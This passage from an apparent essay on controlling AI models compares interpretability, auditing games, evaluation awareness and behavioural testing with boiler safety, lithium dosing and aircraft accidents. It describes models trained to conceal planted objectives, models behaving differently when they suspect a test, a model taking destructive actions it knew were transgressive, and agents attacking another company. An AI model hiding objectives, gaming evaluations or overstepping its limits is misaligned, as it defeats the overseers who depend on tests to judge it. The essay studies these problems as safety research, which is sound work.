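The left-hand term is the error in the reconstructed activity. The right-hand term is a penalty for using features, and *λ* sets its size. The penalty trains the network to describe each piece of activity with only a few features, which makes each feature more likely to represent something a person can recognise.

The features come without names. To label one, researchers or an AI model read the passages where it is most active and guess what those passages have in common. They can test the guess by steering, which means adding the feature's pattern to the model's activity or subtracting it, then observing how the model's behaviour changes. A feature that is active in passages about flattery is a better candidate for a flattery detector if turning it up makes the model flatter people.

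Anthropic has used a dictionary of features to monitor a model during training. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries as *Evaluation Awareness*, describes how Anthropic picked out features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and evaluation awareness, and regularly checked samples of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts for them. This gives the training team feedback that does not depend on what the model writes.

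### Looking for an objective that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true objective of an ordinary AI model, so nobody can tell whether an auditor has found it. An auditing game avoids this problem by deliberately giving a model an objective for auditors to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game at Anthropic and describe it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

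Researchers taught an AI model that the programs that score answers in training reward a number of odd choices, such as putting chocolate in recipes. They trained the model to make those choices even when its answers got worse, and not to admit this when asked. Four teams who did not know about this training then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

Three of the teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. The game shows that people with this access can uncover an objective that the model conceals. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and there were only four teams.

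Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, in 56 AI models and gave an AI agent different tools to audit them. Tools that used the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent a model varied prompts and collected its answers. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's audits. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and behaviours were harder to find in models given extra training not to confess to them.

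That last result limits what either study can show about real models. An objective that arises by accident over a long training run may leave different traces from one that researchers install quickly. The accidental objective might be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide it, or harder, because it may be less distinct and nobody can confirm that it is there.

### How far the instruments reach

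Interpretability researchers openly report that their methods miss a lot. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of features for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million. The model could list every London borough when asked, but they found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Since a dictionary can omit things the model knows, failing to find a feature for a dangerous plan is poor evidence that the model has no such plan.

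*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces step by step how a model's features combine to produce an answer. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

Dictionaries have also done worse than simpler tools in direct comparisons. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Google DeepMind that used dictionary features to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe on the raw activity did better on requests unlike those in the training examples, and the team gave dictionaries a lower priority as a result. Dictionaries can still turn up features that nobody was looking for, which a probe would not, but a developer who already knows what to look for should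 probably start with a probe.

### How developers used the measurements in 2026

OpenAI now requires a model of Astra's class to pass certain alignment tests before its staff may use it widely. It released Astra on 3 September and reported the loss of monitorability in the document accompanying the release. OpenAI justified the release mainly with its alignment tests, in which Astra respected restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools.

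One of those tests placed a forbidden but easier target beside very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more fully that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It has also said that it will not let monitoring worsen beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

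As one kind of feedback got worse, the decision came to depend more on another, the alignment tests. This is defensible if the tests are sound, and some of them measure differences too large to dismiss. But Apollo had warned that its own tests were weak evidence, and the same reason applies to any other test Astra might recognise.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic uses four kinds of evidence to argue that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is present across all situations and that it does not know about. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" based on an examination of the actual training processes, and "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment of the finished models. Only the last judgment depends on feedback from the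 models in question. Together, the four can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, provided they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken both the assessment of the new models and the evidence from earlier ones.

Developers often make decisions about a model by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated a very low alignment risk, and shows no new concerning alignment properties. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" and referred readers to the August report. Comparison saves work, but an error in the assessment of the earlier model carries over to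 the assessment of the later one.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, even though the model often suspected it was being tested. Help Net Security lists the evidence as monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that such judgements remain "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without making clear what result would have changed its decision. He was writing mainly about thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the criticism applies at least as well to internal measurements. A developer can act on a probe's reading more consistently if it decides beforehand which reading would stop a release.

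### Missing instruments and readings without a theory

Developers may fail to learn a model's state because they have no instrument to measure the relevant property. The most important example is the objective a model pursues. To build a probe for it in the usual way, researchers would need many models known to pursue X and many known to pursue X′, but the only such models they have are those in which they planted the objective themselves. Researchers had much the same problem with models' silent recognition of tests until they began to measure it from internals. A team in this situation is like a homeowner with a boiler and no carbon monoxide detector, and a new instrument could solve its problem.

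In other cases developers can take a measurement, but no theory connects it to what they want to know. Engineers understand how wheels lock, so once they have identified that problem they can work out when wheel speed is a good guide to an aircraft's speed. No one can yet do the equivalent for most features in an AI model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The model may have judged its own act to be wrong and gone ahead, or it may only have represented the act as the kind of thing people object to. If it knew the act was wrong and went ahead, more training on what is forbidden would probably do little good.

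Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness and repeated its behavioural audits of the model, along with tests of deception, flattery and biological knowledge. According to the system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results changed little. One interpretation is that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, so the ordinary tests made it look safer than it would be in real use. Another is that the model recognises attempted misuse partly by considering whether a request is genuine. In that case it would do the same with real users, and the experiment disabled a safeguard.

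Both interpretations fit the measurement. More precise measurements of the same kind would not distinguish between them, but a different experiment might. Mowshowitz thinks the second interpretation should not be hard to test, and an obvious test is whether the same representations become active when real users attempt misuse. If they do, the model's behaviour in the tests is a better guide to its behaviour in use than the drop in the audits suggests.

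## Whether safe control requires understanding the internals

AI developers are bad at predicting the effects of training, and their tools for examining a trained model miss a lot. This would matter less if they could keep the model within its safety constraints without understanding its internals. STAMP allows for this possibility, because Leveson requires only that a process model be complete enough for the controller to act safely. A driver who knows how quickly the brake pedal stops the car on wet and dry roads has such a process model, even without knowing anything about hydraulics. So even if developers need a process model, it takes a further argument to show that they need a science of model internals.

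### The good regulator theorem

That argument might come from the theorem behind Leveson's condition that a controller must have a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that anyone who designs a regulator, for example for the traffic around an airport, has to build a model of the system.

In their set-up, the system is in some state *x*, the regulator makes a response *u*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The regulator may choose at random among several responses to the same state. It succeeds to the extent that the outcome does not vary, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

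−Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy follows a fixed rule, *u* = *g*(*x*), with one response for each state.

The proof has two steps. First, suppose that one of the best regulators sometimes answers a state with a response that leads to outcome *z*₁, and sometimes with one that leads to *z*₂. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes more unequal and so lower the entropy. This contradicts the assumption that the regulator already had the lowest possible entropy, so all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. Second, the designer can keep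 one response for each state and drop the others without any loss, which leaves the rule *g*.

A heater in a room makes a small example. Four things can disturb the temperature, and the regulator has two responses.

| Disturbance | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold wind | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
| Open door | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
| Strong sun | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
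| Crowd of guests | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |

If the four disturbances are equally likely and the heater is always on, the room is comfortable half the time and the entropy is one bit. If the heater is on for wind and open doors and off for sun and guests, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero. To follow this rule, the regulator needs one bit of information to tell the two classes of disturbance apart. Identifying the exact disturbance would take two bits, but the second bit would not improve control of the room.

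The "model" in the theorem is only the rule *g*, which can merge states. Someone who watched only the heater could not tell whether it came on because of the wind or the door. The theorem's requirement is therefore weaker than the claim in Conant and Ashby's abstract that the regulator must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", which suggests a copy that matches the original part for part.

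In the same example, a regulator that did the opposite in every case would always make the room uncomfortable, and the entropy of the outcomes would also be zero. Conant and Ashby's theorem is about predictable outcomes, and predictability does not guarantee that outcomes are acceptable, as a safety constraint requires.

### Critics and successors

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". A model usually reconstructs the values of a system's variables, but the theorem does not require a regulator to do that. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) is more favorable to the result,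 but agrees that the original paper makes misleading claims. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally good regulators are not models, but dismissed those as needlessly complex.

The theorem is so weak partly because its regulator sees the state of the system perfectly and has a single, permanent task. Wentworth repairs it by adding an information bottleneck. Suppose the regulator observes the disturbance in the morning and can keep only a short note. In the evening it learns its task, which may be to heat the room, to stop papers blowing about or to have enough chairs ready. A note that said "cold" would be enough for heating the room but useless for the chairs. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the shortest note that always suffices has to record how probable each state of the system is, given what the regulator saw, and such a record is a model in the ordinary sense.

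How detailed the process model must be therefore depends on how many different things the controller may have to do. A company that uses a language model only to sort post into two trays may need only a very coarse process model. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has to enforce many constraints in situations that it cannot list beforehand, which puts it closer to the regulator with the note.

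Researchers have built many artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. In response, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as holding and updating beliefs about its environment. These beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's description, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone would find a model by examining the agent's internals.

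Control engineers have a more demanding result. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976). To see what it requires, let *x* be the number of degrees by which a room is above its setting, *u* the extra heat from the heater, and *w* the steady heat loss from a draught. Suppose the temperature changes at the rate

−*ax* + *u* − *w*

where *a* describes how quickly the room drifts back towards its setting by itself. A simple controller might heat in proportion to the error, so that *u* = −*kx*. The room then settles at *x* = −*w*/(*a* + *k*). With *a* = 1, *k* = 4 and *w* = 5, it stays one degree too cold. A larger *k* makes the error smaller but never removes it.

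The controller can do better if it also keeps a running total of the error and adds heat in proportion to that total. While the room is even slightly too cold, the total grows and the heating increases. The temperature can settle only when the total stops changing, so *x* must be zero. This works for any steady draught, and the controller needs no information about *w*, *a* or the source of the draught.

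The controller's design does assume that the disturbance is constant. If the heat loss rises and falls with the time of day, a running total leaves an error, and to remove it the controller has to contain something that oscillates with the same period. Francis and Wonham showed that, for linear systems in general, a controller that removes the error completely, even when quantities such as *a* change slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. So the controller needs to represent how the disturbance varies over time, but it can leave out much of the system it controls.

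Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind study the situation closest to a training team's. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), they consider an agent that has to keep choosing well after someone intervenes in its environment. If its choices stay close to optimal over a wide enough range of interventions, those choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its success.

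The proof infers what an agent knows from its choices. Suppose a technician has to guess whether a valve is open, and the true probability that it is open is *p*. An experimenter announces that she will force the valve shut with probability *q* and otherwise leave it alone. The technician should guess "open" as long as (1 − *q*)*p* is more than one half. If he switches to "shut" at *q* = 0.375, an observer can work out that *p* is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. By repeating this with other interventions, the experimenter can find out how the valve responds to each of its causes without looking inside the technician's head. The technician could not have chosen so well without this knowledge.

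Richens and Everitt's main theorem covers decisions that don't change the environment, such as a bet or a diagnosis, whereas a training run changes what the team is trying to predict. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that act on their environment. An agent that can reliably reach a wide range of goals over many steps must have learned to predict the effects of its actions.

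These two results support part of the case for a science of alignment. To make good decisions about new data, rewards and users, a team needs to know what causes what, and past correlations are not enough. The researchers who were surprised by emergent misalignment lacked this causal knowledge. But the theorems apply to whatever variables the analyst chooses. If these are "the apparent intention in the training examples" and "the share of misaligned answers", the team needs to know how the first affects the second, and it could learn that from experiments on behaviour alone.

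They also concern agents that perform nearly as well as possible. A controller with a wide safety margin can manage with a worse model. For example, a company that never released anything would hardly need a model at all.

### Boilers that became safer before engineers understood them

No theorem in this group requires a controller to know the mechanism of the process it controls. Understanding the mechanism might still be the only practical way to get the knowledge that safe control does require. Leveson suggests this in her essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994), which compares software with nineteenth-century steam boilers. In both cases people used a dangerous technology before its scientific foundations were developed, and she expects accidents to continue until they are.

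Records from American steamboats allow a check on this. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) estimated how often boilers exploded on the Mississippi and the waters connected with it. Their yearly rates average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, about 9 in 1847–51 and about 2 in 1856–60. The earliest figure is shaky because it rests on only 17 explosions. Even so, most of the improvement came before Congress passed its first effective steamboat safety law in 1852, and while the people who ran the boilers were, in the economists' words, "remarkably ignorant about the theoretical causes" of explosions.

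Much of the progress came from small changes by craftsmen, such as more precisely machined shafts and boilers that a crew could clean in three hours instead of six. Everyone had also noticed that boilers tended to explode at or near the dock and that low water had something to do with it, and some measures relied on this pattern. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level dropped, and the bare metal overheated and weakened. Engineers did not know this explanation, but they knew that low water was dangerous. In the years before 1852, many boats got a separate pump, called the "doctor", which could also fill the boilers at the dock.

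The law of 1852 required inspectors to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. It also required a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering. Langlois and colleagues compared the explosions that followed with a projection of the earlier trend. In 1853 the actual rate was 2.2 per billion person-miles, against a projected 9.5. The law probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because doctor pumps and better water gauges were spreading around the same time. An earlier law, passed in 1838, had made inspection compulsory without specifying what inspectors should look for, and the economists found no effect from it.

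Ignorance did lead to deaths in one respect, because it left room for false theories. Some people believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Others thought that fresh water flashed into steam at enormous pressure when it entered a hot, nearly dry boiler. An engineer who believed the second theory had a reason to withhold water from a boiler that was running dry. Between 1831 and 1836, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested both theories, partly by blowing up boilers. It found that water did not split in this way, and that adding water to a hot boiler lowered the steam pressure, with more water lowering it further.

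In the terms used earlier, the Franklin Institute corrected an error about dynamics, but the correction reached few of the people who needed it. The Institute's report had a print run of only 500, and Langlois and colleagues date wider understanding to 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in 10,000 copies. Edward Marten, chief engineer of an English company that inspected and insured boilers, found that people still believed the gas theory in 1866. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) describes a jury that accepted the theory as the explanation for an explosion in Leicester, though the real cause seems to have been a manhole that weakened the shell.

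Some improvements did wait for research. In many boilers, a large tube carried the flame through the boiler. The pressure of the steam outside could crush this tube, which caused 119 of the 1,046 explosions in Marten's 1866 list. A few strengthening rings around the tube were a simple remedy, but makers adopted them only after careful experiments and many collapses. Even then, some owners saw one boiler after another fail this way and still thought the rings unnecessary.

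Safety devices based on scientific research could also fail. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the history of the Evans safety guard, which used a metal alloy with a low melting point to warn of overheating. The guard grew out of the Franklin Institute's research, and by 1855 the US Treasury had put it on hundreds of steamboats. Government and academic chemists struggled to make an accurate enough alloy, and the device apparently did not work well. Engineers resented the guard, and it had disappeared by the early 1860s.

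The British record is less encouraging than the American one. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* covers boilers that the government did not inspect, such as those in factories and mines. Recorded deaths rose from 77 in the 1830s to 710 in the 1860s. Some of this increase reflects better records and more boilers, but from about 1840 deaths also grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. British engineers could read the same research as Americans, so at least part of the problem was that nobody made owners act on it.

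Marten thought the pressure test was useful for new boilers but unreliable for old ones, because some had withstood double their working pressure despite being dangerously corroded. He believed the surest method was to have someone climb in and examine every part, inside and outside, at frequent intervals. By his figures, 62 of 219 British boiler explosions from 1866 to 1870 came from faults that only such an examination would have detected.

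An inspector inside a boiler could recognize danger without a theory of corrosion, as long as he could see that a plate had worn thin and knew that thin plates burst. AI developers can read every weight in a model, but none of their measurements is as clearly connected to failure as the thickness of a plate.

The history as a whole counts against a strong version of Leveson's argument, which holds that safety has to wait for science. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), a short history of pressure vessels, describes decades of largely empirical progress in which designers and operators learned from accidents. But many people died in such accidents. Langlois and colleagues quote one historian's estimate that boiler explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

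### A drug whose mechanism is still in dispute

Doctors have long controlled processes that nobody fully understands. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium salts calmed patients with mania, and lithium later became a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. The effective dose is close to the poisonous one, and some early patients died. Doctors made the treatment much safer by measuring the lithium level in patients' blood. They commonly aim for 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre, and levels above about 1.5 are a warning sign of poisoning.

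Researchers still disagree about how lithium steadies a person's mood. Doctors can use it anyway because they know a few things about the patient as a whole. A larger dose or dehydration raises the level of lithium in the blood, and a high level does damage that doctors can usually stop by cutting the dose. They learned most of this by giving people lithium and measuring what happened. Lithium can also harm the kidneys and thyroid over many years, which no short trial would reveal, so doctors test those organs at intervals throughout treatment.

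The blood test works because lithium poisoning depends largely on one easily measured quantity, the level of lithium in the blood. Controlling an AI model in the same way would require finding an easily measured quantity that largely determines whether the model causes harm.

### Trial and measurement with AI models

AI developers already fix many problems by trial and measurement. For example, inoculation prompts reduced misalignment, even though the proposed explanation for their effect later led to a wrong prediction.

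In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This result is a strong argument against the view that alignment failures cannot be mitigated until interpretability matures. To reduce a known failure, a researcher can measure how often it occurs, change the training, measure again, and keep the change if the failure is rarer and nothing else has got worse. None of these steps requires understanding what the weights do, and an AI system can repeat them far more often than a human team could.

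But the procedure can begin only after someone has noticed the failure and found a way to score it, and Betley and colleagues noticed emergent misalignment by accident. Mitigation also only makes a failure rarer or milder, which may be enough for flattery but is far from enough for sabotage.

Trying remedies faster also increases the risk of Goodharting. Suppose that one candidate remedy in a hundred hides the failure from the measurement without removing it, as the remedies criticised in *Conditional misalignment* did. A team that tries ten remedies has about a 10 per cent chance of trying at least one of these false remedies. An automated system that tries 200 has an 87 per cent chance, and it may well select a false remedy because it scores well. A developer can protect itself to some extent by keeping a separate set of tests outside the search, provided the false remedy does not pass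 those tests too.

### When trial and measurement are not enough

Boiler engineers, doctors and AI developers can all learn from experience as long as three conditions hold, each of which can fail: the harm shows up often enough to count, it leaves them able to try again, and it is the same whether or not anyone is watching.

Testing cannot rule out sufficiently rare harms. If a harm occurs in a fraction *r* of uses, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance is still 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*, so the harm's absence from the trials cannot exclude rates much lower than that. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. If a particular harm had never occurred in them, its rate could still have been one in 18,000. At that rate, a model that performed ten million tasks a day would cause the harm about 550 times a day.

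Engineers get around this problem by testing under exaggerated conditions. A boiler that holds at one and a half times its working pressure will probably hold at its working pressure for some time, so one test can replace years of waiting. This works because engineers know that pressure bursts boilers. Developers would like to test AI models under stronger temptation than normal, but nobody has established what quantity to increase, or that a model that resists a large amount of it will also resist a small amount. Apollo's contrived scenarios and AISI's nearly impossible hacking challenges are guesses at such a quantity. A theory of why models misbehave would be most useful here, whether or not it was stated in terms of internals.

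People can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors, so this method can fail when harms are irreversible. A steamboat explosion was irreversible for its victims, but engineers could still improve the other boats. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of a loss that ends the enterprise, the chance of surviving a hundred attempts is only about 37 per cent. AI developers can restore the old weights after a bad training run, but they cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights or a weapon that a user has built with a model's advice.

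The usual answer is to start small, as doctors do with a low dose. A limited release helps in the same way if a model that would do great harm with many users or wide powers also does a little harm with few users or narrow powers. This is plausible when the harm comes from carelessness or bad advice, but less so when the model pursues an objective of its own and would gain nothing by acting on it early.

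Finally, the process may behave differently because of the test. Corroded boilers sometimes passed the pressure test, but not for this reason. A patient prescribed lithium may skip the tablets for weeks and take them again shortly before each blood test. The reading may then be normal, and a doctor who relies on it will wrongly believe that the patient has been taking the tablets all along. Doctors know how patients do this, so they can count the remaining tablets or test without notice.

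Evaluation awareness puts AI developers in a similar position, except that they know less about how the behaviour arises and cannot easily run an unannounced test. If they cannot make their tests realistic enough, they can try to detect from a model's internals whether it has identified a situation as a test. This requires much less than a full account of how the model works, but developers still need evidence that the measurement predicts what the model will do when nobody is testing it. They have to get that evidence from a source other than the tests they already distrust.

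## Mistaken belief, admitted ignorance and lack of means

Saying that AI developers have a flawed process model suggests that they believe something false, that they could have known better, and that they could control their AI systems if they knew better. STAMP requires only a mismatch between what a controller believes and what is true, so each of these claims needs its own argument.

### A fuselage that passed its tests

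An engineer could have found the correct Milstar constant in a memo. John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological failure, writes about accidents that no existing information could have prevented. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he calls an accident "epistemic" if it happens because an assumption about a technology turns out to be false, even though people had good reasons to believe it beforehand.

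His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that left Hilo, Hawaii, on 28 April 1988. At 24,000 feet, an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore away, leaving passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out through the hole and died, and 65 people were hurt, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing's engineers knew that the metal skin would crack with age. They had divided it into panels ten inches square, separated by straps that would turn a crack aside. A tear would then open like a flap and let the cabin pressure out harmlessly. The design was meant to tolerate cracks of up to 40 inches, and the engineers believed that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them long before they reached that length.

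They tested these beliefs. They expected broken engine blades to make the worst holes, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. To simulate ageing, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice its design life, and no major cracks appeared.

The aircraft in Hawaii had aged differently. It dated from 1969 and flew short hops in warm, salty air, and the glue between its sheets of skin had not bonded properly. Salt water got into the gaps, corroded the metal and put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many rivet holes in a row, then suddenly joined into a single crack too long for the straps to stop. Engineers knew about such tiny cracks but did not consider them a serious danger, because they did not expect any to reach 40 inches between inspections.

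This was an error about dynamics. The tests failed to correct it because the engineers had designed them around the same theory. People who think a fuselage ages with the number of flights will test it by simulating flights and see no reason to add salt water or bad glue.

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small faults coincide by chance in a complicated system. Perrow's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which involved stuck valves and a warning light hidden behind a tag. Engineers learned nothing new about valves from it, and the same combination would probably never occur again. An epistemic accident, however, is likely to recur until engineers change their theory. In 1954 metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet airliner, which was lost at sea. Investigators could not work out the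 cause from the wreck, and within months a second Comet was destroyed in the same way.

Epistemic accidents are also more likely when a design goes beyond previous experience. Downer thinks this is why aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium, which they had studied for decades, with composite materials. AI developers release new models every few months and cannot be sure how much of what they learned about the last one still applies.

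Emergent misalignment fits the description quite well, since it contradicted reasonable expectations and then appeared in other models. Researchers found it in the laboratory, so the field could learn from it without an accident.

### Whether "flawed" implies avoidable

STAMP can easily describe Flight 243, since Leveson allows for developers being wrong about physical laws. In its terms, Boeing's engineers had a false process model and lacked feedback about corroded joints, but an analyst could have said so only after the accident. Downer objects to the assumption, common among disaster researchers, that recognisable warnings always precede an accident. Inspectors could have looked at the cracks in the 737 without seeing a warning, because nobody yet knew what such cracks could do.

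This is a reason to be careful with the word "flawed", which most readers will take as a reproach. An investigator may then look for the person who ignored the evidence, and the company may add more checks, even though the evidence did not exist and the checks would have applied the same wrong theory.

However, a false belief does the same damage whether or not anyone could have corrected it, and an analyst still has to classify it. Downer himself thinks that organisational errors may cause most accidents, and he expects people to claim an accident was epistemic to escape blame. Even his own example shows signs of both. The aviation industry had long known that some early 737s had defects that made the skin crack. The US investigators called the airline's maintenance programme deficient, though the airline replied that it had met every federal requirement. If the investigators were right,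 the airline was mistaken about the condition of one aircraft, and a better inspection might have grounded it even though Boeing's theory was wrong. Downer admits that not everyone will accept his classification, but says his argument requires only that some accidents are epistemic.

People can also foresee a type of mistake without foreseeing any particular one. Nobody could fairly blame a team for not predicting emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues reported it. But that discovery and subliminal learning now give every developer reason to expect that further training will have effects it has not thought of. A developer can prepare by testing for many kinds of behaviour and releasing a new model gradually. If it does neither, it will have been careless, even if it could not have predicted the details of the next surprise.

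A more basic difference is that Boeing's engineers believed they understood how a fuselage cracks, whereas AI developers say openly that they do not understand their models. Downer's argument is about errors hidden in what engineers think they understand, which he distinguishes in a footnote from what they know they do not understand.

### Developers who know about the gap

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, admitted in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. He called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He hoped that interpretability could detect most problems in a model by 2027, but feared that very powerful models might arrive first.

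In September 2026, Florida's attorney general used such admissions in court when he asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the filing, in which he accuses OpenAI of providing a service "without fully knowing how it works".

The filing accuses the company of going ahead despite its ignorance, which is a different fault from a false belief. Suppose a homeowner has no carbon monoxide detector and knows that the boiler might leak. His beliefs are incomplete but true. If he lights the boiler anyway, the fault is in his decision, because he could have bought a detector or slept elsewhere. In their paper *Reducing Our Ignorance*, Holloway and Johnson argue that software safety is mainly about what people know and how much confidence they can place in it. If so, a good process model would include the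 controller's confidence as well as its beliefs.

The notation used for the thermostat can allow for this. Instead of one believed state and one set of dynamics, the controller gives a probability to each possibility. It accepts an action *u* only if

P( *f*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *H* ) ≤ *ε*

where P is the probability according to the controller's beliefs and *ε* is the largest risk it will accept. The limit *ε* is part of the safety constraint, and applying it is the job of the control algorithm.

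Suppose three companies are each about to release a new AI model. On a fair reading of the evidence, each model has a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm after release, but the public would accept only 1 per cent.

| | Estimated risk | Company's limit | Why it releases the model | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.5 per cent | 1 per cent | It trusts its tests too much | Better evidence, or reviewers who question the tests |
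| Company B | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | It accepts more risk than the public would | A stricter limit set from outside |
| Company C | 5 per cent | 1 per cent | A rival is about to release a similar model | Someone with the authority to enforce the limit |

Only company A has a flawed process model. B has a bad safety constraint, and C has a bad control algorithm. Telling B and C more about the risk would change nothing, because they had already estimated it correctly.

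Company C might say that waiting is dangerous too. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. A company that reasons this way has to estimate the risk of delay as well as the risk of release. The risk of delay depends on what its rivals are doing, which it often does not know. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training, which weakened its competitive position, and then complained that it could not tell whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. So company C's decision may partly reflect a process model after all, in this case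 a model of its competitors.

A known gap can also change what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, and trained and tested at a smaller scale to get "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In November the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore depends heavily on isolating its models during research, and it trains its most advanced ones without live internet access. One would expect these precautions from a controller that knows its beliefs about a model may be wrong.

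### Specific beliefs behind a general admission

To decide to release a model, even people who admit their general ignorance have to believe that the filters are running, that the tests covered the important dangers and that the model cannot leave its sandbox. They can be wrong about any of these.

Philosophers call a similar situation the preface paradox. An author believes every sentence in her book, but says in the preface that it must contain mistakes. This admission is reasonable and honest, but it corrects none of the sentences. If a safety argument relies on 50 independent claims and each is 98 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36 per cent. The argument's writers should expect a mistake, but they cannot use this calculation to find it.

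A developer can be humble about what goes on inside its models and still be overconfident about the safeguards around them. Amodei's essay appeared one month before the gap opened in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. His admission was about the internals of AI models and could not have alerted anyone to unfiltered traffic from contractors. OpenAI had a comparable experience when its own agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

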